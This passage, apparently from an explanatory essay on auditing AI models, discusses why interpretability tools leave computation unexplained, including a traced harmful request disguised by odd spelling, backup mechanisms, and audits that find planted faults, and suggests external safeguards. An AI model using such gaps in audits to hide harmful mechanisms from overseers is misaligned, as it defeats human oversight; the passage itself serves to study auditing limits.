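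Much of a production model's computation remains unexplained, and the unexplained part tends to matter most on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a harmful request disguised by odd spelling, nearly all the computation on the disguised words fell into the error nodes, which represent what the method can't explain. Examining one layer with an SAE doesn't rule out a mechanism in another, and turning off one known route to a behaviour doesn't rule out a backup. Neurons that look harmless individually may also produce something harmful together. Wilson Wu and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for whole networks, but those networks were small and performed one mathematical task.

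An auditor can still report a narrower result, for example that a search with named tools found 45 of 50 planted faults and no others. Readers can use this to estimate how sensitive the search was to faults like the planted ones, but not to kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

Sometimes a company can avoid the problem by putting the safeguard outside the model. The hospital could use an ordinary program to attach a warning to every message in a conversation about medication. An auditor could read all of its code and test it separately. The certificate would then cover the presence of the warning without depending on what the clinician feature does.
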